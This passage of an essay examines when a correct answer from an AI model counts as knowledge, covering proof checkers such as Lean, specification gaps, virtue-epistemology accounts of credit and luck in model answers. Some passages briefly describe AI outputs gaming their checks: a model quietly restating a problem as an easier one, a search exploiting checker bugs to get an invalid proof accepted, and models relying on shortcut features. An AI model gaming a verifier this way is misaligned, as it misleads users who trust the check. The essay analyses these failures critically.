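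Trying again also gives wrong answers more chances to pass the check. The success rate p is an average over many questions, and the source may have no chance of answering some of them correctly. If a conjecture is false, for example, every attempted proof of it is wrong. Even if f is one in a million, a million independent attempts will produce at least one accepted "proof" about 63% of the time. A check that is good enough for one attempt may therefore be much too weak for a system that makes millions.

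Combining checks can reduce f quickly if they fail independently. In the standard fast primality test, a composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing a single round, so its chance of passing ten rounds with fresh random choices is less than one in a million. Asking a language model to check its own answer ten times gives no such guarantee, because it may make the same mistake each time.

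### What a proof checker settles

Generate-and-check has gone furthest in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. In these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked together for 88 hours to find the proof. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and verifying it there. According to Scientific American, certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

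That confidence comes from Lean's *kernel*, a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what wrote it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof that nobody could check by hand. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

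For the kernel, f is tiny but not zero. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers, who traced the error to a kernel bug and fixed it within an hour of the report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to prove any statement. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate bug in nanoda. Independent checkers protect well against accidents, but less well against someone looking for bugs in all of them.

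*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* reports that anyone who read the Collatz "proof", including Claude, could see that it was cheating. The post offers a bet that within a year an invalid proof will get past both human and AI reviewers. A system that searches for anything the checker will accept could find a flaw in the checker without anyone intending it, which is a reason not to treat f as a fixed property of the checker.

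### What it leaves open

The kernel confirms that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person has to read the statement to find out whether it matches what people meant. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model may rewrite a problem into one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) warns that a proof may rely on extra axioms, or on contradictory assumptions placed just before the theorem, but notes that such cases had been rare.

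A wrong answer can pass in any of these ways, so they all count toward f. If one wrong answer in 100 passes by proving a different statement, f is at least 1% however good the kernel is, and a passing answer from a source with p = 1% is again about 50% likely to be correct.

How much reading this takes depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Its statement in Lean is one line, which is easy to compare with that sentence. But the complete computer-checked proof that Claude produced in 2026 runs to 13 million lines, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that the proof makes "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

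The Navier–Stokes problem needs more care, because its statement depends on definitions of smoothness, energy and what counts as a solution. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* left it to mathematicians to say whether a breakdown under an outside force meets the terms of the prize. The official problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. OpenAI's proof establishes statement C, which allows a smooth outside force. Someone who wanted to know what happens to a fluid with no outside force was asking a different question, which a proof of C doesn't answer even after it has been checked.

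The same gap is worse in software because few programs come with an agreed statement of what they should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code that a processor runs. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs covering 239 entry points, and that a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. Unlike tests, which try only some inputs, these proofs cover every input within stated limits. One of the bugs found, in an image decoder, needed about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory to trigger, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it.

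The guarantees hold only for the properties, inputs and assumptions written into each proof, and only for single-threaded programs in a model of Linux. A library that can't crash may still return the wrong result. Metz writes more generally in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

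A proof's assumptions can also be wrong. *Who watches the watchers* describes a compression program that had been formally verified in Lean. Large-scale testing found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error. The proofs about the program were sound, but they assumed that the runtime worked. Anthropic acknowledged a similar risk with FlashProve, a prototype for proving which AI model produced a given reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match.

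### What a better source still buys

A good check nearly closes the gap in accuracy between sources, but a more reliable source still needs fewer attempts to produce a right answer. A source with p = 1% needs 100 attempts on average, while a source with p = 95% needs barely more than one. The difference matters little if each attempt takes a second and the check is automatic, but attempts can be expensive. According to The Next Web, OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in the millions of dollars. Almost no one could afford to repeat an effort of that size 100 times.

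Checking an answer can take more work than generating it, especially when people have to do the checking. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI models to look for security flaws in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program cURL, analysed 34 of the reports he received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability at all. He caught the bad reports by checking them himself, but a more reliable source would have saved him most of the time this took.

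A more reliable source also helps with whatever the check doesn't test. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that deletes its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. A competent programmer would almost never write that program, but a blind search through programs might well find it first. The check would pass both this program and a correct one, so the user's only protection is the source's reliability.

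### When there is no cheap check

Researchers often choose problems because the answers are easy to check. When Anthropic used Claude to look for unknown flaws in software, it concentrated on memory corruption, which people can confirm fairly easily. Logic bugs, where a program breaks an implicit rule for how it should behave, are harder to confirm because they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes an attempt to find them.

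Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the test's 21 known bugs when it reviewed the code with no further help, and 20 when the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to obey. The researchers could grade these attempts automatically because developers had already fixed the bugs, so an input succeeded if it made the old and repaired versions behave differently. A new bug has no repaired version to compare with. For the 316 further bugs that came up along the way, the researchers used a language model as the judge, and the model's errors then become part of f.

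Even a fallible judge of that kind has little evidence with which to assess a forecast. If someone asks in March who will win an election in November, the answer can't be decisively checked until November, which is too late for any decision that depended on it. Even then, if the forecast was a 70% chance for one candidate, that candidate's defeat doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

A medical diagnosis falls in between. A tissue sample may settle it, but taking one can be painful or risky, and a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered anyway. Often the available check is another doctor's opinion. Suppose the second doctor agrees with every right diagnosis and half of the wrong ones, so f is 50%. If the second doctor agrees with a diagnosis from a source that is right 60% of the time, that diagnosis is 75% likely to be correct, well below the 95% for the better source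 with no check. (In practice the second doctor will reject some right diagnoses too. If only a share s of them pass, ps replaces p in both places in the formula, and the 75% falls further.) With a check this weak, the chance that the diagnosis is correct depends mostly on p, and knowing that chance requires a measurement of p.

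## Credit for being right through ability

A success rate describes a source over many answers, and a very good source can still get a particular answer right by accident. Suppose a system with a flawless primality program miscopies one digit of the 12-digit number and runs the program on the wrong number. That number happens to be prime, so the system answers "prime", which is correct because the user's number is also prime. The system used its ability, but the ability doesn't explain why the answer is correct.

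*Virtue epistemologists* explain knowledge by the abilities or character of the knower. On their view, a person knows something when they believe the truth *because of* their own ability, and so deserve credit for being right.

Being right through ability requires more than a reliable process. Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, discusses a man called Temp, who reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer that shows random values. A hidden helper keeps heating or cooling the room to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are reliably true, yet it seems wrong to say that he knows the temperature. A natural explanation is that the helper, rather than Temp's own ability, makes his beliefs true.

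### The archer

Ernest Sosa assesses beliefs the way one might assess an archer's shots, and he holds that knowledge is apt belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains, a shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it hits the target because of the skill. One gust of wind might blow a skilled archer's arrow off course and a second might blow it back into the bullseye. That shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, and the same is true of the answer about the miscopied number.

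The skill in question is a *competence*, a disposition that would make the performer very likely to succeed in normal conditions. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio explain in *The Cake Theory of Credit* that Sosa's competences involve a seat, a shape and a situation. For an archer, these might be the underlying skill, being awake and sober, and good light. For a language model, the seat would be the trained network, the shape would be the condition it is running in, and the situation would include the kind of question. None of this requires an intention to succeed, and Sosa's three assessments apply to a heartbeat as well as to ballet.

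John Greco argues that someone knows something when their reliable abilities are the most *salient* part of the causal explanation of why they believe the truth. Salience depends on what is unusual and on what people want to find out. If a tiger wanders into the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building and the residents panic, the tiger is the salient cause, although nobody would have panicked without a fear of tigers. Greco therefore accepts that whether it is correct to say that someone "knows" can vary with the conversation.

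Wayne Riggs requires the true belief to be attributable to the person as an agent. Linda Zagzebski requires more. She defines an intellectual virtue as a lasting character trait, such as conscientiousness, so good eyesight or a good memory would not be enough.

### Why an achievement might be worth more

According to the swamping argument, a reliable source is only a means to correct answers, as the espresso machine is only a means to good espresso. Defenders of credit reply that success through ability is an *achievement*, and that achievements are valuable for their own sake. An archer who hits the bullseye through skill has done something that a lucky archer hasn't, even if both arrows hit the same spot.

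Zagzebski thinks the coffee comparison misdescribes knowledge. Coffee is separate from the machine that made it, but she takes knowing to be a state that includes both the belief and how the person reached it, much as people judge an action together with its motive. Berit Brogaard argued in 2007 that this broader view of knowing is unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she traces it to the assumption that two things with the same internal properties must have the same value. The standard counterexample is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value for its own sake more than an exact replica because of who owned it. A true belief could likewise be worth more because of how it came about, even if the belief itself is no different.

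The dress example shows that a thing's history can add to its value, but it doesn't show that being produced through ability does so. Ability plausibly adds value in archery, where people care about skill. It is less plausible that it adds value when the truth reached is trivial, such as the number of grains of sand on a stretch of beach, and the primality of a random 12-digit number may well be another trivial truth. Defenders can reply that every achievement has some value as an achievement, even if that value is tiny or outweighed.

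Jason Baehr (2012) doubts that credit explains why knowledge is worth more than true belief, and argues that credit theories give reasons to deny that it is. One of his objections, as Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio report it, is that some true beliefs have no positive value. This is a problem for the view that credit takes its value from the aim, because if reaching a certain truth is worth nothing, being responsible for reaching it would seem to be worth nothing too.

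A defender can avoid that objection by saying achievements are valuable whatever they aim at. But Sosa's own example of a "perfect" murder, in which the shot is excellent and fully creditable to the killer, is awkward for this reply. Few people would say the skill made the killing even slightly better. It seems safer to claim that ability adds value when the success is worth having, which leaves Baehr's worthless truths as exceptions.

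If that is right, the correct answer from the reliable, tested system in version 1 of the prime-number example can be worth more than the guess in version 3. The answer in version 2 has the same advantage, because an ability explains a success whether or not anyone has tested for it. In both cases, though, there must be someone or something to credit.

### The visitor in Chicago

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection concerns a man called Morris, who arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passerby, who knows the city extremely well, says the tower is two blocks east, and Morris believes it at once. Lackey thinks Morris now knows where the tower is, but the passerby's knowledge of Chicago explains why his belief is true. Morris contributed almost nothing, so he has knowledge without deserving credit for it.

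The obvious reply, that Morris deserves a little credit and that a little is enough, makes it hard for the credit view to explain why luck rules out knowledge, as it was meant to. Suppose Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair and thinks, "My husband is in the living room." The man is her husband's brother, whom she had every reason to think was abroad. Her husband is also in the room, asleep in another chair where she can't see him. Mary's belief is true and reasonable, but she doesn't know. (Philosophers call this a *Gettier case*, after Edmund Gettier.) Mary used her eyes and memory, and arguably did more than Morris, so if a little credit is enough for Morris to know, Mary should know too.

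Lackey uses this to pose a dilemma for the view that knowledge requires credit. If the standard for credit is low enough for Morris to meet, people in Gettier cases will meet it too, and credit no longer excludes luck. If the standard is high enough to exclude them, it also excludes Morris and much of what people learn from each other, so knowledge doesn't require credit.

Riggs questions whether Morris knows. If another tourist asked Morris the way a minute later, he would be out of line simply to assert, "It's two blocks that way." Riggs also thinks that Lackey confuses credit with praise. To know the way, Morris must have a true belief that is attributable to him, but he needn't deserve admiration for it.

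Sosa gives Morris partial credit because he thinks testimony works like a touchdown pass. The pass shows the quarterback's competence, but its success shows the competence of the whole team. Greco's later account treats speaker and hearer as acting jointly, so the knowledge is their shared achievement.

Neither of these replies explains why Mary gets no credit. Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, explains it with a distinction of Greco's. Mary's abilities explain why she *has* her belief, but not why it is *true*. Morris's abilities do help explain why his belief is true, since he wouldn't have asked someone obviously drunk or accepted an answer that made no sense.

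Lackey has a counterexample to this as well. A student works for several days on a long proof. One night her roommate secretly deletes a negation sign, and the next night adds one somewhere else. The two changes cancel out, and the student reaches a true conclusion. Her competent work is a large part of why she got it right, so she deserves partial credit, but she was still too lucky for her belief to count as knowledge.

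This seems to show that partial credit is not *enough* for knowledge. Duncan Pritchard's more modest view avoids this objection. He requires only that a knower's success be creditable to their abilities "to a significant degree", and he adds a separate condition to exclude luck. Morris can meet the ability condition, and the student fails the luck condition. The drawback is that credit alone no longer explains what is wrong with lucky beliefs.

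### A user in the visitor's place

Suppose Morris asks an AI model whether the 12-digit number is prime, and believes the answer. The model contributes at least as much as the passerby did, and Morris probably contributes less than he did in Chicago. There, he could have noticed that the passerby was drunk or carrying a tourist map, but the word "prime" looks the same whether the model is reliable or guessing. Unless the number is even or ends in 5, he is unlikely to notice if the answer is wrong.

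People may not be much better at judging human speakers. Michaelian cites evidence that they detect dishonesty only slightly better than chance, so even Morris's ability to screen passersby may explain little of his success. In a city where most people give honest and competent directions, he would usually get the truth even without screening anyone.

Michaelian distinguishes three ways someone who relies on an outside source can help reach the truth. They can select a good source, assemble the arrangement (by setting up a notebook and keeping it current, for example), and decide whether to endorse the output. With an AI model, selection might mean choosing one that has done well on tests with both primes and composites. Assembly might mean giving it a program to run, and deciding whether to endorse its answers might involve noticing that two of them conflict.

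The users in versions 1 and 2 differ in these contributions, even though their systems are equally good. A user in version 1 who chose the system because of its test results deserves some credit for the correct answer, while a user in version 2 who opened whichever chatbot was most convenient deserves very little. The model's own credit, if it can have any, is the same in both versions. So establishing a system's reliability can increase the user's credit without changing how far the system's ability explains the answer.

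Palermos gives a case where the hearer deserves no credit. If Peter Higgs anonymously phoned someone who knew nothing about physics and said that the Higgs boson exists, nobody would say that the hearer now knew it. The caller's expertise would make no difference, because the hearer did nothing to check that the report was reliable. A user who believes any confidently worded AI output is in much the same position.

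### Notebooks, scanners and chatbots

The user might deserve more credit if the model counted as part of the user's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a version of this idea, *extended cognition*, in 1998. They described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes in a notebook what he would otherwise forget. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook, as other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

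Otto set up the notebook himself and takes care to keep it available, so Pritchard thinks Otto deserves credit for his successes with it. In another version, Otto's wife provides the notebook, teaches him to use it and makes sure that the system works. Pritchard finds it hard to judge whether Otto then deserves the *primary* credit, but thinks he still deserves a significant share.

Krist Vaesen's case is closer to AI. Sissi inspects baggage at an airport with an X-ray scanner. Inspectors who see only harmless luggage become much less vigilant within half an hour, so a new scanner occasionally adds a fake image of an illegal object to keep them alert. Because of this, Sissi notices a real bomb and knows that it is there. With the old scanner she would have missed it, even though her abilities were the same. Vaesen concludes that the credit for her being right belongs elsewhere, and that knowledge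 doesn't require such credit.

Kelp replies that the problem in these cases isn't specific to machines. Suppose a doctor's new drug restores Otto's own memory, or a drug keeps Sissi alert. Someone who asks how well Otto uses his memory will credit him for what he remembers, while someone who asks why his memory works at all will give some of the credit to the doctor. Who gets credit depends on the listener's interest, and defenders of credit already had to deal with that. Greco's answer is that people use the word "know" to pick out good informants. For that purpose, it matters whether Sissi's way of spotting bombs works, but not how the scanner came about.

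That answer suits many uses of AI. A colleague who wants to know whether the number is prime can sensibly ask someone who uses a reliable system properly. A teacher, though, may want to know whether a student can test numbers for primality. Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* discusses a similar case, involving a student whom Ken Aizawa calls Otis. Otis skips all his chemistry classes, smuggles note cards into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor finds out, Otis argues that the cards were part of his mind and so he knew the material. The tutor fails him anyway, because the exam was meant to test other abilities.

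Wheeler thinks Otis could have had a case if he had relied on the cards for long enough. For Wheeler, this depends on whether the cards are part of Otis's mind (*extended* cognition) or only a tool that his mind depends on (*embedded* cognition). If they are part of his mind, he knows what is on them before he looks, but if they are a tool, he knows only where to find the information.

Wheeler applies the same distinction to an experiment by Sparrow and colleagues (2011), who had people type forty trivia statements into a computer. People who thought the computer would delete the statements remembered more of them than people who thought it would save them. Whether people in the second group still know the statements they can't recall depends on whether the computer is part of their memory.

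This account fits chatbots badly. One usual sign that a resource is part of someone's mind is that they accept its contents automatically, as they do their own memories. But a user who accepts every answer automatically contributes little that would earn them credit. Michaelian avoids this tension by supposing that Otto watches for signs of tampering or outdated entries, but a user has no comparable way to notice that a model is wrong about a 12-digit number.

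Otto's notebook also contains the address before he looks it up, whereas a model may have to work out whether a new number is prime. So the user has at most an extended *ability* to find out the answer, and doesn't know it in advance.

Palermos would also require the user and the tool to affect each other continuously, as when an astronomer keeps adjusting a telescope in response to what it shows. Someone who spends an afternoon working through a proof with a model might meet this condition, but someone who asks one question and reads a one-word answer doesn't.

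### Sharing the credit

Even where the telescope is part of the astronomer's ability, Palermos thinks that the astronomer deserves only some of the credit. He gives the rest to the people who made the telescope possible, including generations of opticians, mathematicians and machinists. The telescope itself gets none, because he holds that only things that act intentionally can deserve credit. He compares this with Formula One, which has one championship for drivers and another for the teams that build the cars.

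On this account, the credit for a correct answer about a prime would go partly to the user and largely to the model's developers. Some could also go to the many people whose writing the developers used for training. But opticians design a telescope's lens to bend light in a particular way, whereas a model's developers needn't have written any rule for recognising primes, and may not know whether their model can do it. They intended to build a generally capable system, so they deserve some credit for what it can do. Their claim to a particular answer is weaker, perhaps more like a teacher's claim to a former pupil's discovery.

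Michaelian considers and rejects a principle he calls "Credit for us and the machines", which would give the machines a share of the credit by treating a whole system of people and instruments as an agent. Agents, as people ordinarily understand them, have beliefs, make plans and take responsibility for what they do, and the instruments he has in mind do none of these things. When a system includes people, their agency is enough to explain any talk of credit. This judgement was easy to make about thermometers and search engines in 2014, but it is harder to make about a model that writes out a plan and follows it, although nobody has shown that such a model is responsible for anything.

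Dividing the credit raises a further problem. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio compare the usual picture to a cake. Each cause of a success gets a slice according to how much it contributed, and the knower's slice must be big enough. They argue that this makes credit depend on the wrong facts. Different causes may have no common measure, and explanations depend on who is asking. The police might blame a car crash on speed, while city planners blame the layout of the road, and both can be right. Similarly, someone comparing models will attribute a correct answer to the model, and someone comparing training methods will attribute it to the developers. There may be no fact about whether the user's share is 5% or 30%.

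Michaelian thinks the vagueness of "significant" credit is a reason to give up on credit and return to reliability. In his *distributed reliabilism*, the process that produces a belief can include what happens inside an instrument. If someone reads 35°C from a thermometer outside the window, the thermometer's reliability helps determine whether the belief is a good one, just as a neighbour's reliability would if the neighbour had reported the temperature. Whether the user's belief about the prime is a good one then depends on the reliability of the model and user together, and nobody has to divide credit between them. But Michaelian admits he loses the simplest explanation of why Temp doesn't know the temperature.

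### Ability without reliability

Turri argues in *Unreliable Knowledge* that unreliable abilities can earn credit too. Ted Williams, whom he calls the best hitter in the history of baseball, got a hit in about four out of ten attempts in his best year. The ice hockey player Alexander Ovechkin scored 269 goals from 2,159 shots between 2005 and 2010, about one in eight. Many of those hits and goals were achievements, although the players usually failed. So were the first two steps of an eleven-month-old baby who could hardly walk. Turri argues that if knowledge is an achievement, it should also be possible to get it from an unreliable ability, since being unreliable at something is different from being unable to do it.

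Dixon (2020) replies in *Reliable Knowledge* that some achievements do require reliability. Nobody wins an archery competition without hitting the target again and again. Turri is therefore wrong if he means that no achievement requires reliability, and if he means only that some don't, he still has to show that knowledge is one of them.

Turri's other argument relies on the television doctor Gregory House, who usually gets several diagnoses wrong before he finds the right one. Turri thinks House knows what is wrong with the patient once he gets it right. Dixon compares him with Jessica, who is legally blind without her glasses but can identify 25% of pictures, where other people with her eyesight manage 5%. She sees a blurry orange shape and guesses a fruit, then the sun, then a piece of Lego, and learns each time why she was wrong. Finally she correctly guesses that it is a basketball.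 Dixon thinks she doesn't know this until somebody tells her she is right. She and House are both good at thinking of possibilities worth testing, and the knowledge comes from the test.

Dixon seems to be right about knowledge, but Turri's examples are still convincing about credit. Suppose a system finds a valid proof once in every hundred attempts, and a proof checker rejects the other ninety-nine. The system has a real ability, since random text would almost never contain a valid proof, and that ability explains the success. But before the checker runs, an attempt is 99% likely to be wrong, so nobody should say that the system or its user knows the theorem. The system can deserve credit for finding the proof even though the knowledge came only with the check.

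Turri's point is much weaker for a yes-or-no question. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a system that classifies 40% of them correctly does worse than a coin toss, and its correct answers show no ability to tell primes from composites. The guess in version 3 therefore earns no credit, even by Turri's generous standard.

### Can a model know?

To say that a success is due to a model's ability is not to praise the model. The perfect murder is creditable to the murderer, who deserves only blame, and Sosa's kind of assessment applies even to simple animals that nobody would hold responsible for what they do. Much of the resistance to crediting a machine may come from hearing "credit" as "praise". But some accounts of credit do require more than ability:

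| Account | What the bearer of credit needs | Does a trained model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sosa | A disposition that makes success likely in normal conditions | Yes, for questions it answers reliably |
| Greco | Reliable, stable abilities that work together with its other abilities | Plausibly, if a model can have a cognitive character |
| Riggs | Agency, so that the success is attributable to it as an agent | Disputed |
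| Zagzebski | A virtue of character | Doubtful |
| Palermos | Intentional agency | No, if it is an artifact like a telescope |
| Turri | Some real ability, reliable or not | Yes, where it does better than guessing |

Greco's requirement excludes abilities that are strange or fleeting. A model's skill with primes could meet it, since the skill lasts as long as the network stays the same, and it works together with the model's ability to read the question and write an answer. A habit of answering "prime" is just as stable, but it isn't an ability to recognise primes.

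Knowledge usually requires belief as well as credit, and whether models have beliefs is an open question. But according to Dixon, Turri now defines knowledge as an accurate representation that a cognitive ability produces, without requiring belief. If a model's internal states represent the number as prime, and its ability explains why they do, then on this definition the model would probably know that the number is prime.

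Carter and Rupert argue in *Epistemic Value in the Subpersonal Vale* that much of what makes human knowledge valuable may lie in processes that people can't observe in themselves or report. They don't apply this to machines, but if they are right, the lack of a conscious thinker would be a weaker reason to deny that a model's success has the same kind of value.

In 2024 Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about how to define knowledge and whether language models can have it. Models have become far more capable since then, and some have proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. This progress greatly extends what a model could know on Sosa's or Turri's account, but it changes little on Zagzebski's, because a better record in mathematics isn't evidence of conscientiousness.

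Sosa's own theory also allows an answer between yes and no. He calls a belief that is true through competence *animal knowledge*. *Reflective knowledge* also requires a second competence, which is the ability to tell when the first can be trusted. A model would show something like this second competence if it answered questions about 12-digit numbers but declined those about 200-digit numbers it couldn't handle. If it answered both with equal confidence, it would have animal knowledge at most.

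The highest level, *secure knowledge*, requires that the knower not be in danger of losing the competence while continuing to make the judgements. GPT-4 would have failed this condition in 2023, when its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell to little better than chance and it kept answering.

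## What makes a correct answer from a model lucky

A correct answer is lucky, in the sense that matters here, if it could easily have been wrong given how the system produced it. Even a competent system can be right by luck in this way, as when it miscopies a digit of a prime number and tests another number that also happens to be prime. Some luck does no harm, such as luck in finding a good source. A user might open the nearest chatbot and happen to find that it runs a well-tested primality program, but once the program runs, its answer is in little danger of being wrong. Similarly, a witness may be lucky to have looked out of the window during a robbery and still know what happened, because she saw it clearly.

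### Stopped clocks and lottery tickets

In Gettier cases, a reasonable belief is true only by luck. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, retells Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock that reads 8:14. Someone who looks at it at 8:14 has a good reason to believe that it is 8:14, since clocks are usually right, but the belief is true only because they happened to look at that minute.

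A belief is *safe* if the person could not easily have been wrong. Philosophers usually explain this with *possible worlds*, meaning ways things might have been, and call a belief safe if it is true in all the nearby worlds where the person still holds it. The belief about the clock is unsafe because someone who looked a minute later would also have believed it was 8:14 and been wrong.

A belief meets Robert Nozick's condition of *sensitivity* if the person would not have held it had it been false. Suppose someone believes that their lottery ticket has lost, just because the odds against it were ten million to one. The ticket did lose, but they would have believed the same if it had won, so the belief is insensitive. It is harder to say whether the belief is safe. A world in which the ticket won seems close, because only a few balls had to fall differently, but it also seems remote, because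 a win was extremely improbable.

Neither condition works for prime numbers as it stands. A prime is prime in every possible world, so even a coin toss could produce a "safe" belief that it is prime. A common repair is to ask whether the method could easily have given a wrong answer to this question or a very similar one. For a model, this means considering both a second run on the same number and a run on a different number. A coin toss could easily give a wrong answer in either case. A habit of always answering "prime" would give the same correct answer on a second run, but could easily give a wrong answer for a different number.

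### A reliable model that uses the wrong features

Vandenburgh argues that a model can be reliable and still not give its users knowledge. The main example, from DeGrave and colleagues (2021), is a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from two different collections, and the model learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh grants that if such a model were also highly accurate in a real hospital, a doctor who believed its results might be justified. But a correct diagnosis that depended on how the patient was standing would be too much like a correct reading from a stopped clock to count as knowledge.

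Vandenburgh also compares some models to the Blue Bus case from the philosophy of law. A bus causes a crash in a city where one company runs 80% of the buses. That company is probably responsible, but few people think a court should hold it liable on those grounds, because its share of the city's buses has no direct bearing on who caused this crash. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely reports it will be right about nearly all patients, whatever their X-rays show.

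The next premise is that people should know something before they stop inquiring and act on it. Trusting a model means accepting its outputs without further inquiry, so a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Reliability alone doesn't put them in that position. The premise about action is the easiest part of the argument to reject. Doctors often have to treat patients based on a probability, and they would do harm if they waited for knowledge.

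The argument about luck needs a way to decide which errors are nearby. A model might tell gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the picture. It may be very reliable, since gulls tend to be near water. But if someone replaced the gull in a picture with a warbler and left the water alone, the model would still answer "gull". Vandenburgh concludes that the model's correct answer about the original picture was unsafe.

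Elsewhere in the paper, nearness depends on probability. A model that mistakes SARS for Covid can give safe diagnoses where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe. Similarly, in Goldman's example, a driver looking at a real barn in an area full of barn façades is right, but could easily have been looking at a façade. If nearness depends on probability, the model's answer about the gull would be safe wherever warblers hardly ever go near water. The lottery ticket raises the same difficulty, since a small change to the picture can be very improbable. Vandenburgh admits in a note that treating a bird and its background as independent needs some defence.

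Probability seems the better guide for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, but it means the conclusion applies in fewer situations. The bird model's answers are lucky in a zoo, where warblers may well live beside a pond, and much less so on the coast. The X-ray example is stronger because patients often stand a few centimetres higher or lower.

Nor does every use of an irrelevant feature make an answer lucky. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant y, which is 0 or 1 as well, and it calculates

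z = x + 0.3xy,

answering "1" if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The calculation uses y, but the answer is right in all four cases, so it is perfectly safe.

### Where luck gets into an answer

Language models sample their outputs, so every answer depends partly on chance, but that doesn't make every correct answer lucky. Suppose a user asks a model whether a number is prime, and it is. If all the likely continuations end in "prime", it doesn't matter which one the model samples. But if 10 runs in 100 end in "composite", the user who got "prime" had a one in ten chance of getting the wrong answer. Few people would call that safe, though most would if the chance were one in a million, and there is no obvious place to draw the line between the two. Even a model that gives the same answer on every run might be right about this number and wrong about the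 next.

Shortcuts are a different source of luck. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a model might answer "prime" for all 12-digit numbers with those endings and "composite" for the rest. On a test with equal numbers of primes and randomly chosen composites, it would score about 81%. But only about one in 11 of the numbers with those endings is prime. If the user had typed another number with the same last digit, the model would still have answered "prime", and it would usually have been wrong. Its correct "prime" answers are therefore lucky. Its answer of "composite" for a number ending in 4 is completely safe, because no 12-digit number ending in 4 is prime. The same process can therefore give lucky answers to some questions and safe answers to others.

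Some correct answers are plainly unsafe because the solution contains a serious mistake that something else makes up for. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem where a model had to undo a transformation of a point six times. Each transformation had three steps, and the model counted every step as a whole transformation, so it undid only two. It still got the right point, because applying this transformation twice brings any point back to where it started, and two and six are both even. If it had taken three applications to bring the point back, the same mistake would have given the wrong point. The paper's simplest example is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, a method that also wrongly reduces 12/24 to 1/4.

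Other mistakes don't affect the answer, so nothing has to correct for them. GPT-4 got several quotients wrong while correctly concluding that 19,997 is prime, but the conclusion depended only on whether each quotient was a whole number. A small error in the decimals would rarely change that.

Recall is the hardest case. Suppose a model saw 19,997 in a list of primes during training and now answers "prime" from memory, after writing out faulty arithmetic. The answer may be as dependable as the list, and the model may give it on every run. But its memory doesn't help with 19,999, which is 7 times 2,857, if it never saw that number in a list. Whether the answer about 19,997 is safe therefore depends on what counts as "the same process". It is safe if the process is recalling this item, but it could easily have been wrong if the process is answering questions about five-digit primes.

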